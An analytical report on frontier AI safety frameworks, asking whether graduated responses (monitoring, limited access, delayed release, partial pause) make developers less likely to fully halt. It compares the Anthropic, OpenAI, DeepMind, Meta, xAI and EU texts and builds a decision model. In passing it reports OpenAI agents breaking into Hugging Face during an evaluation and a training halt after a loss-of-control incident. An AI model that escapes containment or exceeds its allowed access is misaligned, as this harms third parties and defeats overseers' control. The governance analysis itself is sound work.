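# Whether graduated response options make frontier AI developers less likely to halt

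## What a graduated response is, and what counts as a halt

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Since 2023, many of them have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and handle severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. A graduated response is a set of increasingly severe measures that a developer can take when a model becomes dangerous, from extra monitoring to a complete stop. Critics and defenders of the frameworks disagree about whether the milder measures make a complete stop less likely.

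### Frameworks and capability thresholds

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve published policies. Publishing a framework was voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

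In most of these policies, the developer describes in advance a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, tests its models against that description, and takes further measures if a model reaches the threshold. The thresholds usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously or automate AI research. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. One way to reach the "Critical" threshold is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

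The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes two tests. A model that crosses the first, the capability threshold, could enable extreme harm if the developer released it without additional safeguards. The developer must then judge whether safeguards would make it acceptable to release the model or train it further. Crossing a threshold therefore normally obliges the company to act, and it considers stopping only if the safeguards fall short. The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes thresholds as levels that "would call for heightened mitigations". A halt clause is a passage committing the developer to stop development or deployment in stated conditions, and most of the twelve policies in METR's survey have one.

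### Why a developer often cannot say whether a model has crossed a threshold

A capability threshold concerns what people could do in the real world with a model's help, or what the model could do by itself. An evaluation, or structured test of a model, measures something narrower, such as how well the model answers questions about laboratory work or whether it can break into a practice computer system. Someone therefore has to argue from the test results to whether the model has reached the threshold.

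In biology, it has been hard to show either that the risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not establish that the risk is high, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help someone build a working weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened the case.

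Tests can also understate what a model can do. Scores depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out an ability, through better prompts, added software tools or further training, and METR found that only seven of the twelve policies commit to such full elicitation. Developers also can't rely on accident statistics. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from the historical failure rates of components, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, but estimates for frontier AI remain mostly qualitative and draw on expert opinion.

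Even perfect measurements would not determine what threshold should trigger a response. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that when one developer finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model, that developer and its competitors should all pause related work. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that a laboratory should pause development on such a finding. Those experts could still disagree about which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous. Alaga and Schuett call the definition of a failed evaluation one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme, and they leave it open. A pause is so intrusive that the threshold should be very high, but a high threshold lets dangerous models through. Part of this difficulty comes from the severity of a pause, because the threshold for closer monitoring alone could be much lower.

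In this report, a threshold declaration is a statement either that a model has reached a capability threshold or that the developer cannot rule this out. The weaker kind matters in practice. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Because the evidence rarely compels a declaration, a developer has some freedom over when to make one. The strength of evidence at which it acts is its effective trigger, which may differ a good deal from the trigger written in its framework.

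### The response ladder

A response ladder arranges the possible responses in five steps, or rungs, from the mildest to the most severe. Any response between carrying on unchanged and a halt is an intermediate response.

1. Added safeguards and monitoring. Work on the model continues with more protection around it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company extended its monitoring to every internal deployment that uses tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
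2. Access limited to chosen users. Meta's framework, for example, treats a closed deployment or a limited release as a different case from open publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
3. Release withheld or delayed. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.
4. Partial pause, which suspends one defined activity, such as a training run or a class of tests. Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November 2026 to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
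5. Halt, a stop to all training, or to all use, of a developer's most capable models. OpenAI stopped the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an incident on 20 September 2026, according to a Chinese-language report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Even monitoring, the mildest response, takes extra computing power. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A developer can also combine responses, as Anthropic did when it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed a training run in the same announcement.

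The ladder ranks measures by how much of the company's work they stop, which is only loosely related to how much danger they remove. Withholding a release keeps criminals among the public from using a model, but it doesn't prevent harm from a model that misbehaves during training or testing. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation. Tight containment, on the first rung, may reduce that kind of danger more than a delayed launch, on the third.

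### What counts as a halt

Companies and journalists use the word "pause" for measures of very different sizes. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused "frontier training efforts", which could mean one training run or all of them. Placing such a measure on the ladder requires knowing which activities stopped and which continued.

Alaga and Schuett give a useful inventory. In their scheme a developer whose model fails its evaluations pauses four things:

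- the development of that model, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model);
- its deployment;
- some of the access that customers have to similar models already on the market;
- the publication of related research.

The first two also apply to similar models, but Alaga and Schuett leave open how similar a model must be. The package amounts to a halt if "similar" covers everything at the developer's frontier, but only to a partial pause if it covers a single product line.

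Whether a stop counts as a halt therefore depends only on its scope. It must cover all training or all use of the developer's most capable models. Either is enough, so a company can be in a halt while its customers go on using older products. The reason for a stop does not affect how it is classified, although it matters a great deal for interpretation. The six-week training delay counts as a partial pause even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as a proactive step and said that no particular safety risk had prompted it.

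This report records a halt's length separately from its scope. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its frontier models on 1 October, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. An 11-day halt leaves some hardware idle and delays a launch, whereas a two-year halt could drive away a company's customers and staff and perhaps put it out of business. The definition sets no minimum length, because any minimum would be arbitrary and would exclude every shorter case. An 11-day halt can therefore count as evidence that a developer is willing to stop at all, but not that it would accept a long stop.

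### Two views of the intermediate responses

On the off-ramp view, intermediate responses replace halts that would otherwise have happened. A halt clause is valuable because the company writes it before the pressure arrives. Once a model is finished, with customers waiting and rivals a few months behind, almost any manager will prefer the less disruptive option. If the only choices are to stop or to carry on despite an admitted danger, carrying on is hard to defend to staff, directors and regulators, and some companies will stop. If an intermediate measure is available, the same manager can take visible, respectable action that leaves the schedule mostly intact. This doesn't require bad faith, because each measure looks proportionate beside the last one, the company itself judges whether the measure suffices, and the evidence is nearly always vague enough to support that judgement. By the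 time a halt is plainly necessary, the company has spent years responding to risks without one. The standard for acceptable risk can also loosen. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a danger of "risk creep" when developers count only the risk their own model adds to what already exists, because each addition is small compared with a rising background.

On the honest-declaration view, developers declare that a model has crossed a threshold earlier and more truthfully when the required response is less drastic. The company that runs the tests also interprets them and bears the consequences. If a declaration would force a ruinous stop, the company can use ambiguous evidence to avoid making one. It can commission another study, question the test, or describe the model as close to the line but still under it. The halt clause then never takes effect, however strict its wording, because nobody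 in the company certifies that its condition has been met. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic gave a version of this argument for rewriting its own policy. Higher thresholds would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare them, which could have misled the public about the risk. With a milder response, the company makes the declaration on weaker evidence, puts safeguards in place months sooner, and tells governments what it knows. Halts may even become more likely, since outsiders cannot press for one over a danger they have never heard of.

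### Three separate questions

People who argue about graduated responses tend to conflate three questions: whether halts become rarer, whether declarations become more honest, and whether total risk falls. The off-ramp view is mainly an answer to the first. It compares what a developer does when it has milder options with what the same developer would have done, on the same evidence, without them.

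A developer is honest when what it declares matches what it knows. More declarations would indicate greater honesty only if developers had been declaring less than they knew. A company that gained a reputation for caution from announcements that required little of it might declare that its models had reached thresholds when they had not, and outsiders would then learn less from its declarations.

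Total risk depends partly on what other developers do. GovAI also reports Anthropic's argument that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not. In that case, one company's halt could leave the world no safer. But if the argument is wrong, a developer could use it to justify continuing when it should stop.

Graduated responses can make halts less frequent while either raising or lowering total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that ten models are equally dangerous and that a halt removes all the danger from a model. Under a stop-or-continue rule, the developer admits the danger of two models and halts both, while the other eight go ahead without safeguards. With graduated responses, it admits the danger of eight models, halts one and adds safeguards to the other seven. Halts fall by half and admissions quadruple, but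 total risk falls only if the safeguards remove more than a seventh of the danger from each model they cover.

We can't observe the same developer making the same decision both with and without graduated options, so the evidence on all three questions is indirect. The frameworks set out the responses a company may choose, but they don't establish what it will do. Theories of choice and disclosure explain why a middle option might matter, though their results depend on assumptions about costs and motives. Insiders have seen the pressure firsthand, and many of them have a stake in how others judge the decisions. The record of 2025 and 2026 includes actual declarations and pauses, but it covers only a few companies over a short period and omits any threshold that a developer privately suspected it had reached but never declared. Experiments can isolate the effect of adding a middle option, usually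 with individuals who are choosing for small stakes. Courts, bank supervisors, health authorities and police forces offer far more cases and a longer history, but in most of those cases an outside authority decides which response applies, whereas a frontier developer mostly decides for itself.

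## What the framework texts provide between continuing and stopping

The frameworks differ on what a developer may do if a model needs protections that are not ready, who decides, and how long a temporary arrangement can last. Anthropic used to set out the steps in order but replaced that procedure in February 2026. OpenAI's framework still has an explicit halt clause for its highest level of danger.

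### Anthropic's sequence until February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, paired each capability threshold with a set of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL) standard. ASL-2 was the baseline. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 required defences against persistent misuse and against theft of the model's weights by criminals and most other non-state attackers.

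Anthropic's staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, and if they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a substantial period in which it could not rule the danger out even though a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold. The rule eases the problem described in the honest-declaration view, because Anthropic could strengthen its safeguards without first concluding that a model was dangerous. But it had to notify a US government body whenever a model needed more than ASL-2 safeguards.

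If a model needed ASL-3 and Anthropic could not meet that standard immediately, the company would begin with interim measures, which were quicker or simpler but had to give the same level of assurance. Anthropic might block some of the model's responses, switch to a weaker model for a particular subject, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. It might also move the weights to an isolated network to protect them from theft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve such measures but had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic would choose whichever measures met the safety criteria with the least change to its customers' experience.

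If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the weakness was in security, it would delete the weights. These steps were mandatory once interim measures had failed, but Anthropic called such a failure unlikely and wrote that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

Under a separate rule for training, Anthropic would track each new model's abilities during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If the new model became at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until it had put that security in place and established that it was sufficient. Training could resume before defences against misuse by customers were ready. The pause would apply to every new model at least as capable as the existing one, so it could amount to a halt, although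 smaller models could still go ahead.

The policy also included a milder restriction for models that came out just below a threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer could limit how much further the company scaled up training before ASL-3 was ready. The usual allowance between full assessments was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

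None of these steps had a deadline. Anthropic promised to act "promptly", but a model could operate under interim measures for as long as two executives judged them equivalent to the full standard. On paper, the interim measures involved no loss of safety, so the off-ramp view has support here only if the executives judged equivalence too generously.

Anthropic wrote this sequence for ASL-3 alone. It expected higher thresholds, such as substantial help to a state weapons programme, to require ASL-4, which it had not yet defined. It promised to describe the safeguards for those thresholds before it trained or deployed a model that reached them. Anthropic therefore gave more detail about the responses for a level it proved able to meet than for the levels where it might have had to stop.

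### Exceptions and earlier changes

Under a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

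Anthropic had already revised the link between thresholds and responses. Under its blunter first policy, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, changed the response to a model that could replicate and adapt autonomously. Previously, that ability automatically raised the required safety standard. Anthropic made it a checkpoint that would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation, because it now believed that the abilities it had originally described did not need the ASL-3 standard. A milder response thus replaced a required upgrade, as the off-ramp view would predict, but the change could equally have been a sensible correction to a threshold set too low.

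Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in March 2025, dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company developed models at the current one. The company thought that keeping the commitment would add unnecessary complexity, since thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. Anthropic could therefore approach a higher level without having decided how to recognise it.

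### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and reorganised the policy around plans and reports. Anthropic now separates the mitigations it will pursue whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. The ambitious map from capabilities to mitigations is one of the recommendations. Anthropic's stated reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements.

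Version 3.0 drops the earlier promise to stop unilaterally. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition, which was a reason for an exception under version 2.2, now helps determine whether Anthropic would pause at all.

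Anthropic has replaced the old sequence largely with disclosure. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report describing what its models can do, how they might cause harm and which mitigations are active. Each report must address any gap between the company's measures and its recommendations for the industry. In some circumstances, Anthropic must also appoint outside reviewers, who see the report with few or no redactions and publish an assessment of its reasoning.

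A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, that would match everything found by participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it had moderate confidence of meeting it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company's archive of former goals, records that Anthropic completed the work on 6 October 2026. Anthropic grades its progress in public but does not treat the goals as hard commitments, so missing this one would have embarrassed the company without obliging it to stop any training.

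Anthropic has kept revising its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Version 3.4, which appears to be the latest, keeps the structure of version 3.0, including an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

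Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold for AI research. That threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold of two years of average progress in a single year. Meeting it required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers.

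### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels used in the earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) because they had played no part in its operations.

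A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI may continue to develop it with suitable security, but must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deploying it. Limiting access to trusted users can be one of those safeguards. The requirements vary by area. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. For a model that is High in self-improvement, the only listed requirement is security controls.

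A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model would qualify if it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks without human help. At this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The wording of this halt clause is almost identical in all three areas.

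The clause uses the word "specified", so read literally, it lets OpenAI end the halt by writing down a Critical standard before it has built anything that meets it. A separate rule then requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Together, the two rules allow work to resume once OpenAI has defined the protections and judged them adequate.

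The scope of the clause is also unclear. Stopping "further development" could mean stopping work on the model that reached the threshold, which would be a partial pause, or on every model of comparable ability, which would be a halt.

When a halt would begin depends on the area. OpenAI gives two signs of Critical self-improvement. One is a superhuman research agent, which could in principle appear early. The other is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If OpenAI relied on the second sign, the halt would begin only after months of greatly accelerated research.

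### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews the test results and the safeguards. It can then decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies and outside testing. The framework sets no deadline for that research, so a finding can be delayed while it continues. But OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

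When the group assesses safeguards, it can recommend deployment, request more evidence, or propose different deployment conditions and stronger protections. Abandoning the model is not a listed recommendation, although OpenAI is not allowed to deploy a High or Critical model while its safeguards are inadequate. The group should also strive for actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while mitigating severe risks. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

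That preference for the least disruptive measure is the clearest textual support for the off-ramp view, and Anthropic's old rule about customer experience resembles it. Both apply only among measures that control the risk, so their effect depends on how strictly the company judges whether a measure does. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised version 2 on this point because its sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

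OpenAI may also adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's footnote was looser, since a rival only had to be on track to pass a threshold and Anthropic did not promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival. Neither exception mentions halts, but lower requirements would make a halt easier to avoid or end.

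### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In version 2 of its framework (April 2025), OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, now that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the existing framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by December 2026, so version 2 remains in force.

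OpenAI has also described rules in other documents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and said it was still writing a framework to codify the practice.

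By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and again before public release. A threshold rule lets work continue until someone finds that the model has crossed a line, whereas a review rule keeps the model at its current stage until someone approves the next one. An ambiguous test result therefore no longer automatically favours continuing. OpenAI still controls the approval, and wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" be involved.

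OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet Californian and European requirements. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Keeping the documents separate could matter for enforcement, because a regulator may find it harder to rely on a halt clause that appears only in the voluntary one.

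### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the EU code

Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (2025) that its response "may" involve putting deployment or further development on hold until adequate mitigations were available. This wording allows a pause but does not require one. The company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

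Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 was firmer. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk, it would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. If a model gave significant help towards such a scenario without fully enabling it, Meta would withhold release and work to reduce the risk.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 reverses the usual order of the ladder. If keeping a system running would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, xAI would temporarily shut the whole system down until it had developed a more targeted response. The milder measure is the way out of the shutdown, whereas under Anthropic's version 2.2 it was a way to avoid one.

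The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If they do not, they must first take appropriate measures, which include withholding the model, restricting its availability, withdrawing it or recalling it "as necessary". The company makes the initial judgement, but the AI Act separately gives the European Commission the power to request restriction, withdrawal or recall. None of the company frameworks gives an outside body a comparable power.

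| Framework | Rungs named | Is a halt required? | Who decides | Time limit on intermediate responses | What ends the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, replaced) | Interim measures; withdrawal of the model; deletion of weights; training pause | Training pause required if ASL-3 security is missing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None | ASL-3 protections in place |
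| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Planned mitigations; Roadmap goals; Risk Reports; some outside review | No general promise to stop alone | Anthropic | Risk Reports every 3 to 6 months | For a Roadmap goal, completion or revision |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Security controls; safeguards before release; trusted access; halt on development | Required at Critical, with unclear scope | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | None stated | A specified Critical standard, then adequate safeguards |
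| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (February 2025) | Mitigations; hold on deployment or development | Optional | Company governance bodies | None stated | Adequate mitigations |
| Meta (February 2025) | Restricted access; no release; stop to development | Required for the affected model at the highest level | A leadership team | None stated | Sufficient reduction of the risk |
| xAI (August 2025) | Removal of user accounts; temporary shutdown of a system | Shutdown required if xAI finds that running the system unjustifiably raises catastrophic risk | xAI | None stated | A more targeted response |
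| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Mitigations; restriction; withdrawal; recall | No proceeding with a model while its risk is unacceptable | The company, under Commission supervision | None stated | A finding that the risk is acceptable |

Most of these arrangements end when the developer judges its own protections adequate, and none sets a fixed limit on how long a temporary measure can replace the full one. A deadline would make it easier to test the two views. If an interim measure expired after, say, 90 days unless the company met the full standard, it could still encourage early declarations without becoming a permanent substitute for stopping.

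### How an outside assessment rated the texts

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

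The assessment found that companies generally did not specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development. They also did not quantify how much risk they would accept. This is compatible with METR's finding that most of the twelve policies contain a halt clause, because a company can promise to stop if its safeguards prove inadequate without specifying a capability threshold for stopping. A response plan with that gap lists the available measures but leaves the choice among them to the people under pressure to continue. The assessment dates from December 2025, before Anthropic replaced its sequence.

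If Anthropic never had to withdraw a model under version 2.2, nobody can tell from the framework's wording alone whether the interim measures worked or Anthropic's executives accepted them too readily. Companies can also stop for reasons unrelated to a threshold, as OpenAI did after the incident of 20 September 2026.

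## What theory predicts when a middle option is added

A developer's choice among the responses in its framework depends on the drawbacks of each one and how much danger it removes. Nuclear strategists, regulators and legal economists have studied decisions in which someone can respond severely, mildly or not at all. Many argue that without a middle option, people usually do nothing. Others warn that a middle option weakens the severe one. A small numerical model shows how both can be true of the same decision.

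### Kahn's ladder and flexible response

The image of a response ladder comes from nuclear strategy. In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn arranged the possible stages of a conflict between nuclear powers on a ladder of 44 rungs, with a decision to make at each rung before going higher. The Harvard Crimson's review (1965) describes the bottom rung as an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top rung as "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. According to the magazine Prospect, Kahn had earlier written as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggested that leaders could manage a confrontation step by step. He offered the ladder as an aid to studying how crises grow and recede, and Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022)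 notes that he warned against treating it as a rigid template.

Kahn also thought the United States handled the middle of the ladder badly. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009), he described Americans as unwilling to start using moderate force for limited aims, yet too willing to use extravagant force once committed. An AI developer would be acting similarly if it did nothing about a series of warnings and then stopped everything after an accident.

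The same problem divided NATO. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on massive retaliation, the threat to answer an attack with much greater force, including nuclear weapons. This was cheaper than keeping a large conventional army. Critics replied that nobody would believe the threat in a minor crisis, because carrying it out could get American cities destroyed. From 1961 the Kennedy administration favoured flexible response, which added conventional and limited nuclear options. Several European governments objected that these preparations showed America was reluctant to use its largest weapons on Europe's behalf, and so made an attack more likely. NATO adopted flexible response in 1967.

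Adopting the doctrine did not by itself create the options. American nuclear war plans still typically consisted of one or two all-out strikes until 1974, when Defense Secretary James Schlesinger announced a range of smaller ones. A developer's framework can likewise name an intermediate response that nobody at the company has prepared.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave arguments for both sides. He thought that limits hold best at conspicuous lines, such as the line between using no nuclear weapons and using one, because an opponent can erode a vaguer limit in small steps. He also explained that giving up one's own options can help. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy believes that it will fight. By this reasoning, a halt clause should be simple and leave no way to avoid halting, whereas a series of graduated responses adds complexity and offers alternatives.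 But Schelling also thought graduated resistance could be useful, because it may still change the mind of an attacker who did not believe a threat and has already begun to move.

The analogy with AI fails in two ways. First, the top rung of Kahn's ladder is the catastrophe, so lower rungs help by keeping leaders away from it. For an AI developer, the top rung is a halt, which is the protective act, so staying on a lower rung may leave the danger in place. Second, deterrence works on an opponent, who may back down when threatened. A halt clause binds the developer that wrote it, and threatening to stop does not make a dangerous AI system safer. The analogy still supports the narrower point that people hesitate to carry out a response that would hurt them far more than the occasion seems to justify.

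### Penalties too severe to use

Regulators face a similar difficulty when their only penalty is drastic. An agency that can only revoke a broadcaster's licence will rarely do so over an ordinary breach, and the broadcaster knows it. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid addresses this problem. An inspector begins with persuasion and, if the firm does not comply, moves on to a warning letter, a fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the licence and finally its permanent loss, but most cases end in the first few steps.

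The pyramid depends on the severe sanctions at its top, though it is sometimes taken as an argument for mild regulation. Firms respond to persuasion partly because they expect something worse if they refuse. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, suggested that regulators may secure compliance best as "Benign Big Guns", which speak softly but have both severe sanctions and a hierarchy of lesser ones. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, disputes this as a general theory. It draws on research in which nonviolent resistance to governments succeeded twice as often as armed struggle, but did worse when accompanied by a violent wing. A harsher final step can therefore undermine the milder ones, at least where that step is violence.

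For frontier developers, the more important difference is who escalates. In the pyramid, a regulator imposes stronger responses on a reluctant firm, whereas a developer under its own framework has to impose them on itself, at its own expense, after deciding that its safeguards have failed. The theory therefore supports intermediate responses only when they are combined with a credible halt, preferably one that an outsider can impose.

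A related argument from economics is that people demand more evidence before imposing a harsher penalty. Earlier models of law enforcement treated the size of a fine and the chance of conviction as separate choices, so a government could save money by catching few offenders and punishing each as heavily as possible. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, objected that where courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so maximum penalties for every offence may encourage crime. Not all studies of actual trials support this. However, a developer deciding whether to halt has a stronger motive than a juror to demand more evidence, because it would bear the penalty itself.

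A less burdensome response should have the opposite effect. Teichman (2018), a legal scholar, describes lesser offences designed so that, in effect, conviction requires less evidence and the penalty is reduced because the risk of error is higher. Penalties then rise with the probability that a defendant deserves them. A framework that prescribes monitoring on weak evidence and a halt on strong evidence has the same structure.

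Siegel and Strulovici (2019) proved in *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing* that adding a third verdict, a milder form of "guilty", to the best possible two-verdict system can always raise expected welfare without making anyone more likely to be convicted or lengthening any sentence. In their numerical example, the court convicts when the probability of guilt exceeds one third and imposes two thirds of the sentence that would suit someone certainly guilty. The third verdict halves this sentence for defendants whose probability of guilt lies between one third and one half.

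In that example the milder verdict replaces the severe one in a class of cases, which is the substitution the off-ramp view warns about. Welfare still improves because the sentences minimise society's losses from punishing the innocent and sparing the guilty. A developer choosing between a halt and a milder response may care about different losses.

### A model of the developer's choice

The following model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real company. It is based on decision theory, which Connolly (1987) applied to a juror's choice of verdict in *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals*.

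A developer believes that its new AI system is dangerous with probability p. If the system is dangerous and the developer does nothing about it, the developer counts a loss of L, which includes as much of the harm to other people as the company takes into account. It has three choices:

- Continuing unchanged has an expected cost of pL.
- An intermediate response costs c_M and removes a share r of the risk, so its total expected cost is c_M + (1 − r)pL.
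- A halt costs c_H and removes all the risk.

The developer chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. It declares a threshold crossed only when it acts, so its effective trigger is the lowest p at which it acts.

If the developer can only halt or continue, it halts when p > c_H/L. If the intermediate response is also available, the developer starts using it when p > c_M/(rL) and halts when p > (c_H − c_M)/((1 − r)L).

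If c_M is less than r times c_H, adding an intermediate response lowers the effective trigger and raises the trigger for a halt. The condition is a safe assumption because nobody would use an intermediate response that removed risk less efficiently than a halt. The size of each change depends on the numbers, but both changes always occur under this assumption. The honest-declaration view describes what happens at the lower trigger, and the off-ramp view describes what happens at the upper one.

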